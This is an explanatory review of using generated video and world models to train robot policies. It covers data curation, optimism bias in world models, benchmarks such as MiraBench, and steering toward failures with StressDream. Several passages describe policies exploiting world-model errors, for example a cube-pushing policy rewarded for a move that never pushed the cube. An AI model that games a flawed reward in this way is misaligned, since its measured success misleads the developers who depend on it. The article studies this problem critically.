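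A faster version of DreamDojo, which removes the noise in 4 steps instead of 35, produces about 11 frames per second, so a person with a virtual-reality controller can steer a robot that exists only in the generated video. Recording such sessions would give demonstrations with known commands, without inverse dynamics. However, Gao and colleagues did not train a policy on DreamDojo's output. They demonstrated teleoperation, tested policies in the model, and used it to choose between proposed actions before a robot carried them out. Choosing actions this way raised success at packing fruit by 17% over the best single policy in one group.

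According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Nvidia has released the model's weights, code and robot-specific training data, so others can try it as a data source for free. Gao and colleagues warn that it does poorly on unusual actions such as slapping, and that policies often have higher success rates in the model than on the robot, which is known as optimism bias.

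### Checking the recovered actions

A generated video might show a gripper closing around a cup while the inverse dynamics model recovers actions that would stop the gripper a centimetre to the left. The video would look perfect, but a policy trained on this pair would learn to close on the rim. Other errors can't be detected from video even in principle. For example, a gentle and a crushing grip on a rigid cup can look the same, so video alone may not reveal the force.

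*RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang et al., 2026) checks the actions by replaying them. A vision-language model first scores the physical plausibility of each generated video, and a program discards those below 3 out of 5. A simulated robot then carries out the recovered actions, producing a second video. A small classifier estimates the probability that the two videos show the same motion, and the program keeps the episode if this probability exceeds 0.5.

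The classifier needs no human labels. To make matching pairs, the researchers replayed the known actions from real recordings in the simulator. To make mismatched pairs, they combined a real recording with a replay from another moment, or from another episode of the same kind of skill. This forces the classifier to compare movements instead of recognising the task.

Kim and colleagues trained some policies on about 3,000 real recordings and others on the same recordings plus 10,000 generated episodes. They then fine-tuned the policies for two sets of simulated tasks. They also varied the tables, objects, lighting and backgrounds in the generated scenes.

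| Data before fine-tuning | GR-1 Tabletop, 300 demonstrations per task | GR-1 Tabletop, 1,000 per task | DexMimicGen, 100 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 15.4% | 27.9% | 44.6% |
| Real and DreamGen episodes | 19.5% | 32.1% | 46.4% |
| Real and varied scenes, unfiltered | 22.7% | 34.0% | 49.3% |
| Real and varied scenes, filtered | 29.3% | 34.6% | 57.6% |

Filtering added 6.6 points with 300 demonstrations per task and 8.3 points on DexMimicGen, but only 0.6 with 1,000 demonstrations. Each Tabletop figure comes from 1,200 trials, so the 0.6-point gain is well within the noise. The filter seems most useful when the developer has few demonstrations of the target task.

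Two filters that checked only the video's plausibility reached 22.8% and 23.0%, hardly better than no filter. Kim and colleagues examined 400 generated episodes by hand and found 27 with a plausible video but wrong actions. RoboCurate discarded 19 of those 27, while one of the video filters discarded 1.

Those cases make up only about 7% of the sample, so they may not explain the whole gain. Jang and colleagues had also replayed recovered actions in a simulator and traced most problems to the videos, not to the inverse dynamics model. The findings are compatible if the replay check also catches bad videos. For example, no set of actions will reproduce a video in which the arm bends in a way no real arm can.

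However, the check compares only the robot's motion in the two videos, so it can miss errors in what happens to the object. If the generated cup sticks to an open hand, the arm's path may still match perfectly, and only the first plausibility check could catch the error.

For tests on real robots, Kim and colleagues generated four candidates per episode and kept the one with the best match. On an ALLEX humanoid, this raised the score from 37.5% with DreamGen data to 47.9% on a familiar task, from 33.3% to 43.8% with a new object, and from 12.5% to 25.0% on a new pouring behaviour. These gains are uncertain because each task had only 24 trials. On a second humanoid, success at lifting an unfamiliar box rose from three in 32 trials (9.4%) to five in 32 (15.6%).

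### Trial and error inside the model

Behaviour cloning can only train a policy to copy the generated demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries its own actions, and training favours those that earn a reward. With a world model, these attempts can take place in generated video. The policy receives an image and chooses a chunk of actions, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy continues from those. At the end, a reward model classifies the attempt as a success or failure.

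Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, and the later HaWMPO both use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. Attempt *i* with reward R_i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), each success gets an advantage of about +1.6 and each failure about −0.5.

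World-VLA-Loop is designed around attempts that nearly succeed. Liu and colleagues found that existing world models often showed a successful grasp even when the given actions would just miss. They collected 35,000 simulated episodes of successes and near misses to train their own model, then adapted it to each new task with about 50 of each. They also added a component that predicts the reward from the same internal features as the video. The full cycle has four steps:

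1. Train the world model on successes and near misses.
2. Improve the policy by trial and error inside it.
3. Run the new policy on the real robot and record its successes and failures.
4. Add these recordings to the data, retrain the world model, and repeat.

Step 4 matters because an improved policy makes different mistakes, as it did in RoboCoEvo.

Liu and colleagues tested the world model by giving it recorded actions and checking whether its video showed the same outcome, success or failure, as the real attempt. The outcomes matched in 88.5% of cases on average. Without near misses in the fine-tuning data, agreement on three tests fell from 90–92% to 54–66%, which is little better than guessing if successes and failures were equally common. Removing the reward component lowered agreement to 68–80%.

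On six simulated LIBERO tasks, training inside the world model raised average success from 82.9% to 95.7%. Training directly in the LIBERO simulator, with true rewards, gave about 98.6%, though that figure averages over more tasks. On a real arm, each policy had 30 trials per task:

| Task | Starting policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
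| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The total gain is large, but the second round added only four successes per task, which could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show whether the world model was the best use of the robot's time. A developer could instead add the successful real attempts directly to the policy's demonstrations, but neither the starting policy nor the LIBERO comparison tests this.

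Long tasks remain difficult. The video deteriorates badly after about 300 frames, so Liu and colleagues left out LIBERO's longest tasks.

### How a policy exploits a model's errors

After the first round, the cube-pushing policy had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube. The world model did not represent this position accurately, and training had rewarded a movement that did not push the cube. Adding recordings of the policy's real behaviour corrected the problem in the next round.

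This can happen even if no single error is large. Suppose pushing the cube succeeds 30% of the time both in reality and in the world model. Moving in front of the cube never works in reality, but succeeds 60% of the time in the model. Trial and error inside the model will favour moving in front of the cube. The success rate in the model then rises from 30% to 60%, while the real one falls to zero.

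*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem in these terms. Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π in reality, and J_M(π) its expected reward in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

J_M(π₁) > J_M(π₂) but J(π₁) < J(π₂)

The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, so the result does not show that training will find it or that the loss will be serious. The paper also derives a time horizon within which a planner can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

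False rewards do the most damage when a policy is still weak. Liu and colleagues' reward component agreed with the true outcome in 78% of tests on the cube task. If it misjudges successes and failures at the same rate, a policy that truly succeeds 26.7% of the time would earn a correct reward in about 21% of attempts and a false one in about 16%. About 44% of its rewarded attempts would then be failures, and GRPO would reinforce them as strongly as real successes. Training on the policy's own attempts could make this worse, because such training steers the policy toward whatever earns rewards.

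Errors also accumulate over a rollout. *WoVR* (2026), which also trains policies in a world model, lists this accumulation and the policy's changing behaviour as causes of misleading rewards. In World-VLA-Loop, a LIBERO task takes about ten passes of 24 frames each. If each pass had an independent 2% chance of a decisive error, about 18% of rollouts would contain at least one.

Even with accurate video, a policy can fail to learn a task if the model judging its success is wrong. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained with a vision-language model as its only source of reward. On a nut-fitting task, the vision-language model often signaled success too early. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task.

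### Scoring hallucinations

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, try to limit exploitation by reducing the reward for unreliable video. They use "hallucination" for generated events that diverge from what would really happen. A detector examines each chunk of eight generated frames, together with the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It returns a score H between 0 and 1, and the reward R becomes

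R′ = (1 − αH)R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, a success earns 0.85 instead of 1.

To train the detector, the researchers generated video from recorded actions and compared it with the real recording. The training target gave equal weight to similarity of visual features, depth, motion, and image quality. On 50 chunks labelled by people, the detector ranked a hallucinated chunk above a sound one 94% of the time. Image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, so the hallucinated chunks tended to look better than the sound ones. This makes image quality an odd choice for a quarter of the training target.

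The starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task. Chen and colleagues compared HaWMPO with two other methods that train policies in world models: WMPO and a version of WoVR without its world-model update step.

| Method | Average | Spatial | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 48.7% | 61.5% | 36.3% | 48.2% |
| WMPO | 56.8% | 67.8% | 48.0% | 54.6% |
| WoVR, simplified | 60.9% | 69.2% | 49.6% | 64.0% |
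| HaWMPO, α = 0.3 | 63.7% | 77.2% | 52.2% | 61.6% |

The simplified WoVR matches HaWMPO without the detector, so scoring hallucinations accounts for 2.8 of the 15 points gained over the starting policy. Nearly all of those 2.8 points come from the Spatial tasks. On the Goal tasks, the detector lowered success slightly, although a stronger penalty (α = 1) gave 66.2% success. A developer would need real trials or a trusted simulator to choose α.

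The formula also has a weakness. At α = 0.3, a completely hallucinated success still receives a reward of 0.7, while a failure receives zero. If it is the only success in its group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the penalty, so its advantage is the same as for a reward of 1. The penalty has an effect only when the group contains other successes. If one of them has a hallucination score of zero, its advantage is about 2.0, compared with 1.2 for the hallucinated success.

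HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials across two tasks on a real G1 humanoid, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the starting policy. These differences are too small to rank the three policies.

### Where the gains were measured

The table collects the average scores on real robots.

| Method and comparison | Familiar tasks | New object | New behaviour | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGen, against real data only | 37% to 46% | – | 11% to 43% | 0% to 29% |
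| RoboCurate, against DreamGen data | 38% to 48% | 33% to 44% | 13% to 25% | – |
| World-VLA-Loop, against starting policy | 20% to 52% | – | – | – |
| HaWMPO, against starting policy | 68% to 80% | – | – | – |

The first row is for the GR1 humanoid and the second is for ALLEX. Seven of DreamGen's 13 tasks in new scenes also required new behaviours. The real-robot evidence for training by trial and error covers only tasks that the policy and the world model had both been trained on, with some changes in object position.

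All these figures measure task progress. None of the four studies counted collisions, excessive force or close passes to a person. In DreamGen's pouring task, a robot that picked up the bottle and then spilled its contents over a keyboard could earn the same half mark as one that picked it up and stopped.

Practising in generated video keeps clumsy early attempts off the real robot, which both Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give as a reason for using it. But World-VLA-Loop still has to run each new policy on the robot to find its failures, including the policy that had learned to exploit the model. A developer could change the imagined reward to penalise touching a person, but the penalty would only work if the world model showed the contact whenever the policy's actions would cause it.

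## Why world models show too few failures

World models often show success when the robot's actions should fail. This optimism bias probably comes from the training data, where almost every episode ends in success.

### How a model can learn to disregard actions

Suppose a data set holds 1,000 videos of an arm carrying a cup to a tray, and the cup arrives in 980 of them. A world model receives the first frame and the robot's actions and has to predict the rest of the video. It can get the ending right 98% of the time from the first frame alone. The videos hardly ever show what happens when the gripper is off-centre.

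Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, turn this into a short proposition. Let x be the situation, a the action and f(x, a) a model's prediction of whether the task succeeds. Suppose the data contain only one action for each situation, a = π(x). Then the predictor

h(x) = f(x, π(x))

agrees with f on every recorded example and has the same training loss, although it does not take the action as an input. Training therefore has no reason to prefer f.

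This holds even if the data include failures. If operators always dropped the wine glass and never the mug, a model could fit the data by learning that wine glasses fall. Ruling out h requires recordings of different actions taken from the same situation, with different outcomes. The proposition shows only that a model can ignore actions without penalty. Trained networks may still learn what actions do. For example, a network that has seen grippers miss bowls may correctly predict what happens when a gripper misses a cup.

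A video model has to use the actions to some extent, because the arm fills much of the picture and its path follows the commands. But the model can get the object's motion wrong with little increase in training loss. For example, it may generate a video in which the gripper closes beside the cup, yet the cup still rises with the arm.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the problem by splitting the model's prediction into two factors:

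p(v | o₀, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o₀) × p_residual(v | o₀, a)

Here v is the generated video, o₀ the first image and a the action sequence. The prior covers what usually happens in such a scene, and the residual covers what the actions change. With a 98% success rate, the prior odds of success are 49 to 1. If the residual favours failure by 10 to 1, the odds still favour success by 4.9 to 1, so about 83% of the generated videos show the cup arriving. The model should treat a gripper opening in mid-air as near-conclusive evidence of failure, but a model trained on successes has had little chance to learn that.

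Yang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis but do not measure the two factors. Some measurements by Xu and colleagues fit it well. They tested Cosmos Policy, a released model that predicts actions, future images and a value between 0 and 1 for how well the task will go. On one set of simulated LIBERO tasks, the model's predicted value averaged 0.603 for actions that succeeded and 0.601 for actions that failed. It ranked a successful action above a failing one about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

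### How MiraBench measures the bias

To define optimism bias, Yang and colleagues take action sequences that fail in reality and let the world model generate a video from each. Y is 1 if the video shows the task succeeding and 0 if it does not:

optimism bias = average of Y over truly failing actions

failure preservation = 1 − optimism bias

They start from successful recordings of a humanoid robot and of two-handed tasks, then change the commands in one of six ways but keep the first image unchanged.

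| Perturbation | Change to the commands |
|---|---|
| Weak grip | Hand commands halved from 40% of the way through the episode |
| Premature release | Hand commands cut to 2% while the robot carries the object |
| Carry slip | Hand movements shifted a quarter of the episode earlier, with the arm unchanged |
| Contact oscillation | Three cycles of shaking added to both arms around contact |
| Wrist tilt | Both wrists turned by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees |
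| Approach overshoot | Arm movements enlarged by 30% |

Every task gets the weak grip, the premature release and one of the other four failures. Half of the 12 model configurations receive the altered commands as numbers. The other half accept only text, so they receive a description of the failure, such as the robot letting go of an apple before reaching the crate.

A vision-language model, InternVL3-78B, scores each altered video by comparing seven late frames with those of the normal video and judging for each whether the object is in the same general place. If at least four of the seven match, the altered video counts as biased. The benchmark's human annotations cover 906 videos, and the automated verdict matched human judgments in 87.8% of 294 clear-cut cases.

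| Model | Input | Tasks completed with normal input (%) | Failure preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B, before post-training | Commands | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| DreamDojo 2B, after | Commands | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo 14B, before post-training | Commands | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo 14B, after | Commands | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos 2B | Commands | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos 14B | Commands | 54.0 | 15.4 |
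| Cosmos 14B | Text | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| WAN 2.1 | Text | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| WAN 2.2 | Text | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | Text | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0 | 35.9 |

Post-training the 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo model on recordings of mostly successful robot attempts raised task completion from 14% to 92% but lowered failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that such training improves the wrong ability. The 14-billion-parameter model's failure preservation was 12.8% both before and after post-training, so the larger size did not help.

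The drop for the smaller model is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the percentages in the last column are multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each model had 39 test cases and that the smaller model fell from 19 preserved failures to nine. DreamDojo also learns a particular robot's commands only in post-training, so the earlier version may have reacted to the altered commands more or less arbitrarily. It completed few tasks even with normal commands. A model that seldom shows a recognisable success has few chances to show a false one, so poor video can be mistaken for resistance to bias. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about WAN 2.1, which has the best score in the table.

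The low scores after post-training are more convincing. Every model adapted to the robot and driven by its commands preserved fewer than a quarter of the failures, and the true share may be lower. On videos from the smaller DreamDojo model, the automated judge missed about 22% of the cases that people called biased. At that error rate, a model that never showed a failure would score about 22%, close to the 23.1% that the smaller DreamDojo model received.

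Scores for the text-driven models are not directly comparable because the instruction describes the failure. Even so, Cosmos 14B showed the described failure in only 31% of cases. Happy Horse's score of 56.4% is probably too high, because the judge caught only a third of that model's biased videos in the comparison with human judgments.

Another problem is that Yang and colleagues assumed MiraBench's altered actions would fail and did not run them. Xu and colleagues ran actions altered in the same six ways, at several strengths, on simulated LIBERO tasks. In their test set, 1,196 attempts (71%) succeeded and 484 failed. That rate does not carry over to another robot at other strengths, but a robot may well still hold an apple when its grip command is halved. If some of MiraBench's altered actions would have worked, the videos that showed them succeeding were correct.

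The bias also appears when researchers change the scene rather than tamper with the actions. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for small changes, such as moving a basket, that sharply lowered a policy's success rate in a reference simulator, then ran the same policies in seven world models. In 95.2% of the comparisons on one simulator, the world model understated the change in success rate.

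*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) offers some evidence to the contrary. It presents Prophet, a world model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from the BRIDGE data set, and includes videos in which Prophet still generates realistic failures, such as the arm stopping short of its target or drifting away after contact. The videos show that such a model can generate failures, but not how often it does so when it should. A model can also produce these failures by drawing the arm correctly. If the arm stops short, nothing touches the object, so it stays put. A slip is harder to generate because the arm's path looks the same whether or not the object moves with it.

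### Repairing a model with executed failures

If the data lack different actions from the same situation, a developer can add them. Xu and colleagues do this with a method called CureWM. They take a successful demonstration, keep its actions up to a chosen moment, and alter the rest by several different amounts. They run each version in a simulator or on a real robot to see whether it fails. They then fine-tune the released world model on the failures, the altered attempts that still succeeded, and the original data, without changing the model's design or training objective.

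The table compares models fine-tuned for the same number of steps with and without the altered attempts, which all came from the Goal tasks. A value above 0.5 counts as predicting success. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a successful action gets a higher value than a failing one.

| LIBERO tasks | Failures rated as successes | Ranking accuracy | Successes rated as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
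| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.50 → 0.74 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.52 → 0.63 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.47 → 0.59 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.48 → 0.49 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

The 30.2% on the Goal tasks is the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9%. The other rows show some transfer to tasks from which CureWM had no altered attempts.

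Measuring optimism bias alone is not enough. On LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks, both models show almost none because they rate nearly everything as a failure. They cannot distinguish success from failure, so a developer who used one to screen actions would reject almost all of them, good and bad. Failure preservation has the same weakness, since a model that always showed the cup falling would score 100%.

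The source of the failures mattered too. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 altered demonstrations that had failed with training on 140 fresh failures from a policy's rollouts, keeping the number of successful attempts and training steps the same. Training on the policy's failures lowered the share of failures rated as successes from 79.3% to 66.9%, but it lowered the values of good and bad actions almost equally. The average gap between the two was 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the altered demonstrations. This is expected from the proposition, because a policy's failure usually comes without a success that starts the same way. However, the test failures were of the same kinds as the altered demonstrations, which favours CureWM, and its advantage might be smaller on other kinds of failure.

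A video model called Ctrl-World was adapted to a scene in which a real robot arm picks up and places a cup, using only successful demonstrations. It then predicted a success-like ending for 65 of 71 real failures. An ending counted as success-like if the predicted final image was closer, in the model's internal features, to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. In separate tests, such predictions occurred for 10 of 30 failing sequences with CureWM, compared with 27 after further training on ordinary successes.

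This distance measure probably exaggerates the bias. For 15 failing sequences, it classified 13 of the scene-adapted model's predictions as successes, while three human raters, by majority vote, classified eight as successes. For CureWM, the measure counted six successes and the raters counted none. The raters therefore confirmed the improvement, but they found less optimism in the scene-adapted model than the measure did.

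Failed episodes that harm a cloned policy can still be useful to a world model, which needs to learn, for example, that a cup falls when the gripper opens. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) tested both uses with 8,000 failed episodes of a block-pushing task. Adding them lowered the success rate of behaviour cloning from 15.1% to 13.6%. For a policy trained by trial and error in a world model, adding them raised the average success rate from 17.3% to 18.5%, but this gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

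Xu and colleagues ran into this conflict because Cosmos Policy uses the same network to choose actions and predict their results. After 5,000 training steps with altered grasping attempts, the model opened a simulated drawer in 17 of 30 trials, compared with 28 before this training. Training for 20,000 steps brought it back to 26. Developers can avoid this drop in performance by keeping the world model and the policy separate.

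Other projects include failures in the training data from the start. World-VLA-Loop, for example, includes near misses. Liu and colleagues also show videos in which the model responds plausibly to action sequences absent from its fine-tuning data, which they attribute to its earlier training on other simulated tasks. *WorldGuide* (2026) combines scripted errors and noisy control in a simulator with failures from half-trained versions of the policy. The scripted errors supply coarse mistakes, such as knocked-over objects, while the half-trained policies supply close calls over whether a grasp holds.

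### Rare outcomes lost in sampling

A developer who looks at only a few videos can miss a failure even when the world model gives it the right probability. For example, an open bag of coffee beans may or may not spill when dropped. If the model gives a spill a probability of 2%, there is an 82% chance that none of ten independently generated videos shows one, and a 45% chance that none of 40 does. A developer needs 149 videos for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spill. At one to two minutes per video, typical of one large driving model, generating them takes two and a half to five hours of computing for a single action sequence.

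Training a new model on an old one's output can also remove rare events. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). When each model learned only from text or numbers that its predecessor had generated, the rarest cases disappeared first, and later models produced a narrower and narrower range of outputs.

Suppose 10,000 real episodes contain five encounters with a hand in the workspace. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and generates 10,000 new episodes, the next model learns only from those, and so on. The number of encounters varies by chance from round to round, and once it reaches zero it stays there. The probability that it has reached zero is 0.7% after one round, about 21% after five and about 42% after ten.

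Optimism bias would make the loss systematic. If each model generated the event half as often as it occurred in that model's training data, the expected number of events would fall from five to 0.16 after five rounds. A filter that keeps only successful episodes, like MimicGen's, would remove more.

The usual reply to warnings about model collapse is that developers can keep the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round of their language model test, the model got only slightly worse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each round's generated data to it. The error in their mathematical model stayed below a fixed limit, and experiments with text, molecules and images gave similar results. Neither paper tested robot video.

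Mixing in real data also helps with the hands. If half of every training set is the original real data and each model shows the event half as often as its training set does, the rate in the training set settles at two thirds of the real rate, or 3.3 encounters in 10,000 episodes instead of practically none. Real data stop the decline but do not correct a model's bias, and they can preserve only events that somebody recorded. Training loops such as World-VLA-Loop also differ from training on generated data alone, because they add new real recordings in every round.

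### Steering towards a named failure

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for rare outcomes instead of waiting for them to turn up. With a fixed starting scene and fixed actions, a diffusion model's starting noise alone decides which video comes out. One noise vector may lead to a spill and another to a clean placement. StressDream adjusts the noise until the video shows the outcome that the developer has named:

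1. Draw random noise ε and generate a video from it.
2. Ask a vision-language model whether the video shows the named event, such as spilled coffee beans. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no).
3. Calculate how to change the video to raise this score, and use that direction to adjust the noise. This shortcut avoids tracing the calculation back through all 50 denoising steps.
4. Correct the noise so that it still looks like an ordinary random draw.
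5. Repeat ten times for robot manipulation or 20 times for driving, and keep the video with the highest score.

Step 4 prevents the search from forcing a failure into the video. Ctrl-World's noise is a vector of 57,600 independent entries, each with variance 1, so its length is almost always close to √57,600 = 240, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. StressDream penalises noise whose length deviates from this value, whose entries are correlated, or which contains more energy at some spatial frequencies than at others. High probability density would be a poor criterion, because the all-zero vector has the highest density and random sampling almost never produces anything close to it.

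Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a simulated car whose steering command was reversed at random 20% of the time. They could calculate which action sequences might lead this car into a forbidden circle. StressDream found most of the dangerous sequences and raised few false alarms. Without step 4, it produced collisions on safe sequences.

They then fine-tuned Ctrl-World on successful and failed attempts at six tasks, including stacking blocks, putting a knife into a light bowl and moving an open bag of coffee beans. For 100 action sequences that had failed on the real robot, the model's videos showed a failure in 54% of cases without steering and 94% with steering.

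Recall doesn't measure false alarms, and StressDream also generated failures for some demonstrations that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these were risky and had succeeded by luck. This is plausible because their tasks involve a good deal of chance. A developer could check it by repeating the flagged actions. If a demonstration's actions fail 10% of the time, 20 repetitions have an 88% chance of producing at least one failure.

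### Downweighting lucky demonstrations

Steering the world model towards failure also provides a way to curate successful demonstrations, which the earlier scores do not. Seo and colleagues took 40 successful demonstrations per task and steered the model towards failure on each one. They kept a weight of 1 for demonstrations that still succeeded and reduced it to 0.1 for those that failed in the steered video. Because they applied the weight both when drawing examples and when computing the loss, a down-weighted demonstration had roughly a hundredth of the normal influence.

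A policy fine-tuned with these weights succeeded in 71% of real trials, compared with 39% for one fine-tuned on all demonstrations weighted equally. With 20 trials per task for each policy, the difference is well beyond chance. The comparison lacks a policy trained with the same number of demonstrations downweighted at random. The CuraEval study showed why that control matters, but its random subsets tended to make policies worse, so removing data alone is unlikely to explain the 32-point gain.

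The trials counted a spill or a fallen knife as a failure, so the higher success rate implies less damage of some kinds. They did not measure contact with people. A developer could name a different event in step 2, such as the gripper striking a hand, if the world model can generate it.

### Failures the model has never seen

Seo and colleagues tested that condition with Vista, a world model for driving. They compared the original model, which had no collision data, with a version fine-tuned on data that included collisions. They steered both towards a crash, but the original could not produce one. Its steered videos matched the description of a collision less well than the fine-tuned version's unsteered videos did. In one example, the other car vanished just before the cars would have collided.

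Steering a world model can only find outcomes, including rare ones, that the model has learned. If a robot arm's model was trained on recordings without people in the workspace, it will probably not show the gripper hitting a hand, however hard a developer searches.

The result also makes an unsuccessful search hard to interpret. StressDream did not generate spills from a closed coffee bag, which was correct, while the original Vista did not generate collisions because of a gap in what it had learned. Both searches produced videos in which nothing went wrong. To distinguish between these cases, a developer can give the model the starting image and actions from a real collision, ideally one staged with a padded dummy hand. If the generated video still shows no contact, a collision-free video for any other action is not evidence of safety.

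## Generating hazardous situations on purpose

Anyone who wants hazards in a data set has to choose which ones to generate, because a simulator contains a hand only if somebody puts one there, and a tool such as StressDream searches only for events that a developer has named. Several projects take the hazards from a risk analysis, while others search for conditions that make a robot fail or reuse failures already recorded on camera.

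### From a list of hazards to a data set

Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, borrow their method from classical risk engineering. The method has five steps, shown here for the arm that carries cups from a dispenser to a tray.

| Step | Result for the cup-carrying arm |
|---|---|
| List everything that could be harmed | The hands of the worker and of bystanders, as well as cups, tray and robot |
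| List how each item is exposed | A hand is exposed to the moving arm, and a finger to the closing gripper |
| Write out the causal chain | The dispenser blocks the camera's view, the software misses the hand, and the arm keeps moving |
| Simulate the chain, vary it and label it | Thousands of scenes with a half-hidden hand, each marked with its distance from the gripper |
| Train on the result | A detector that warns of a hand, or a policy that stops for one |

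Odinokov and Yavorskiy forbid any filtering in the first step, because an item left out at that point never gets a scenario. In the fourth step, a program injects the fault into a 3D model of the workplace and varies the lighting, viewpoint, human pose, sensor noise and the objects that block the view. The simulator stores the position of everything in each scene, so it can label the scenes automatically.

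In one worked example, a humanoid robot in a kindergarten must not put anything within 10 cm of a table's edge. A simulator can label each placement of a can as safe or a violation by measuring only the can's distance from the edge.

The hand is harder to label because it moves. Suppose the hand can approach at 2 metres per second, the arm moves at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot needs 0.3 seconds to detect the hand and stop. The two can close a gap of up to 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 metres before the arm stops. A detector trained to warn at 0.1 metres would warn too late, so the label has to depend on the time left before contact.

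Blocked views cause another labelling problem. If no camera sees the hand, the images contain no evidence for the label "hand present". A detector trained on such scenes can only learn to associate the dispenser with danger. It would be better to label the blocked view itself and train the robot to slow down until it can see the area again.

These labels can train a detector, but a policy also needs demonstrations of stopping, which somebody has to supply.

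Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose the pipeline but report no measurements. Developers have generated hazards for perception before, though. Gao and colleagues describe a simulated data set for detecting indoor fires, which are difficult to film in real life.

### A red team and a blue team

Six sides from which the hand can enter, five speeds, ten arm positions, four kinds of lighting, five gloves or sleeves and five obstructions give 30,000 combinations for this one causal chain. A developer can instead cover every pair of values, which takes at least 60 scenes because there are 60 combinations of entry side and arm position alone, but this can miss accidents that happen only when three things go wrong together.

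Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios*, propose a game instead of trying to list every hazard. A red team, which can be a person or a program, looks for a physically possible sequence of events in the simulator that uses the objects in the scene and causes harm. When the red team succeeds, the blue team adds a safety rule that would have prevented the harm, and the red team tries to get around the new rule. The game logs every attempt, so it would produce a data set with many examples close to the border between safe and unsafe.

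The score would also have to count completed tasks, because otherwise the blue team could win by forbidding the robot to move. The red team could win by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, much as a policy can exploit a world model, so a developer would have to check the red team's winning scenarios for such flaws before training on them.

Dorofeev and colleagues have not run the game, but they did run a small test in which a model had to recognise whether a can stood too close to a table's edge. The data came from five simulator videos and included no real images. When the model called a frame unsafe, it was right 99% of the time (its precision), but it found only 69% of the unsafe frames (its recall). Frames from one video look much alike, so if the training and test frames came from the same videos, these results overstate how well the model would do on new ones.

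### Searching near the failure boundary

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports far more measurements, all from simulation. RoboGate varies eight conditions of a pick-and-place task, including the object's mass, size and friction, the error in the robot's joint positions and the number of obstacles. The aim is to find the boundary at which the robot succeeds half the time, since tests under very easy or hopeless conditions provide little information.

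The search has two stages. The first spreads 10,000 runs evenly over all conditions for each of two robot arms. The program then divides the range of each continuous condition into ten bins and finds those with a success rate between 30% and 70%. The second stage adds 10,000 runs for one arm, a Franka Panda, within the ranges these bins span. The 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

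Kim fitted a formula for the friction μ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass *m* kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

The formula gives a friction of 0.43 for 0.1 kg and 0.82 for 1 kg, although Kim's text gives 0.62 for 1 kg. Anyone who used 0.62 as an operating limit would expect a 50% success rate, but the formula predicts about 38%.

A 50% failure rate is a strange limit for an operating rule, since RoboGate's own deployment test requires at least 92% success and no collisions. Under the same fitted model, the arm would reach 92% success with a 0.1 kg object only at a friction coefficient of about 1.1.

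The evidence that the second stage helps is weak. Kim used the runs to train a model that predicts failures, and its AUROC rose from 0.754 with the first stage alone to 0.780 with both. But the second figure comes from 20,000 runs of the Franka and the first apparently from 10,000. Kim also gives 0.754 as the result for 20,000 evenly spread runs, but doesn't describe a separate experiment. A fair comparison would need a model trained on 20,000 evenly spread runs, with both models tested on the same data.

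The 50% success boundary may also be the wrong place to look for safety problems. RoboGate concentrated 30% of its second-stage runs on slippery, heavy objects, where the arm often ran out of time. Collisions were the most common failure at high friction, where the arm succeeded most often. Searching near the 50% line can therefore miss conditions in which a robot that usually succeeds hits something. A developer could instead search for the boundary between contact and no contact, but none of RoboGate's eight conditions involves a person.

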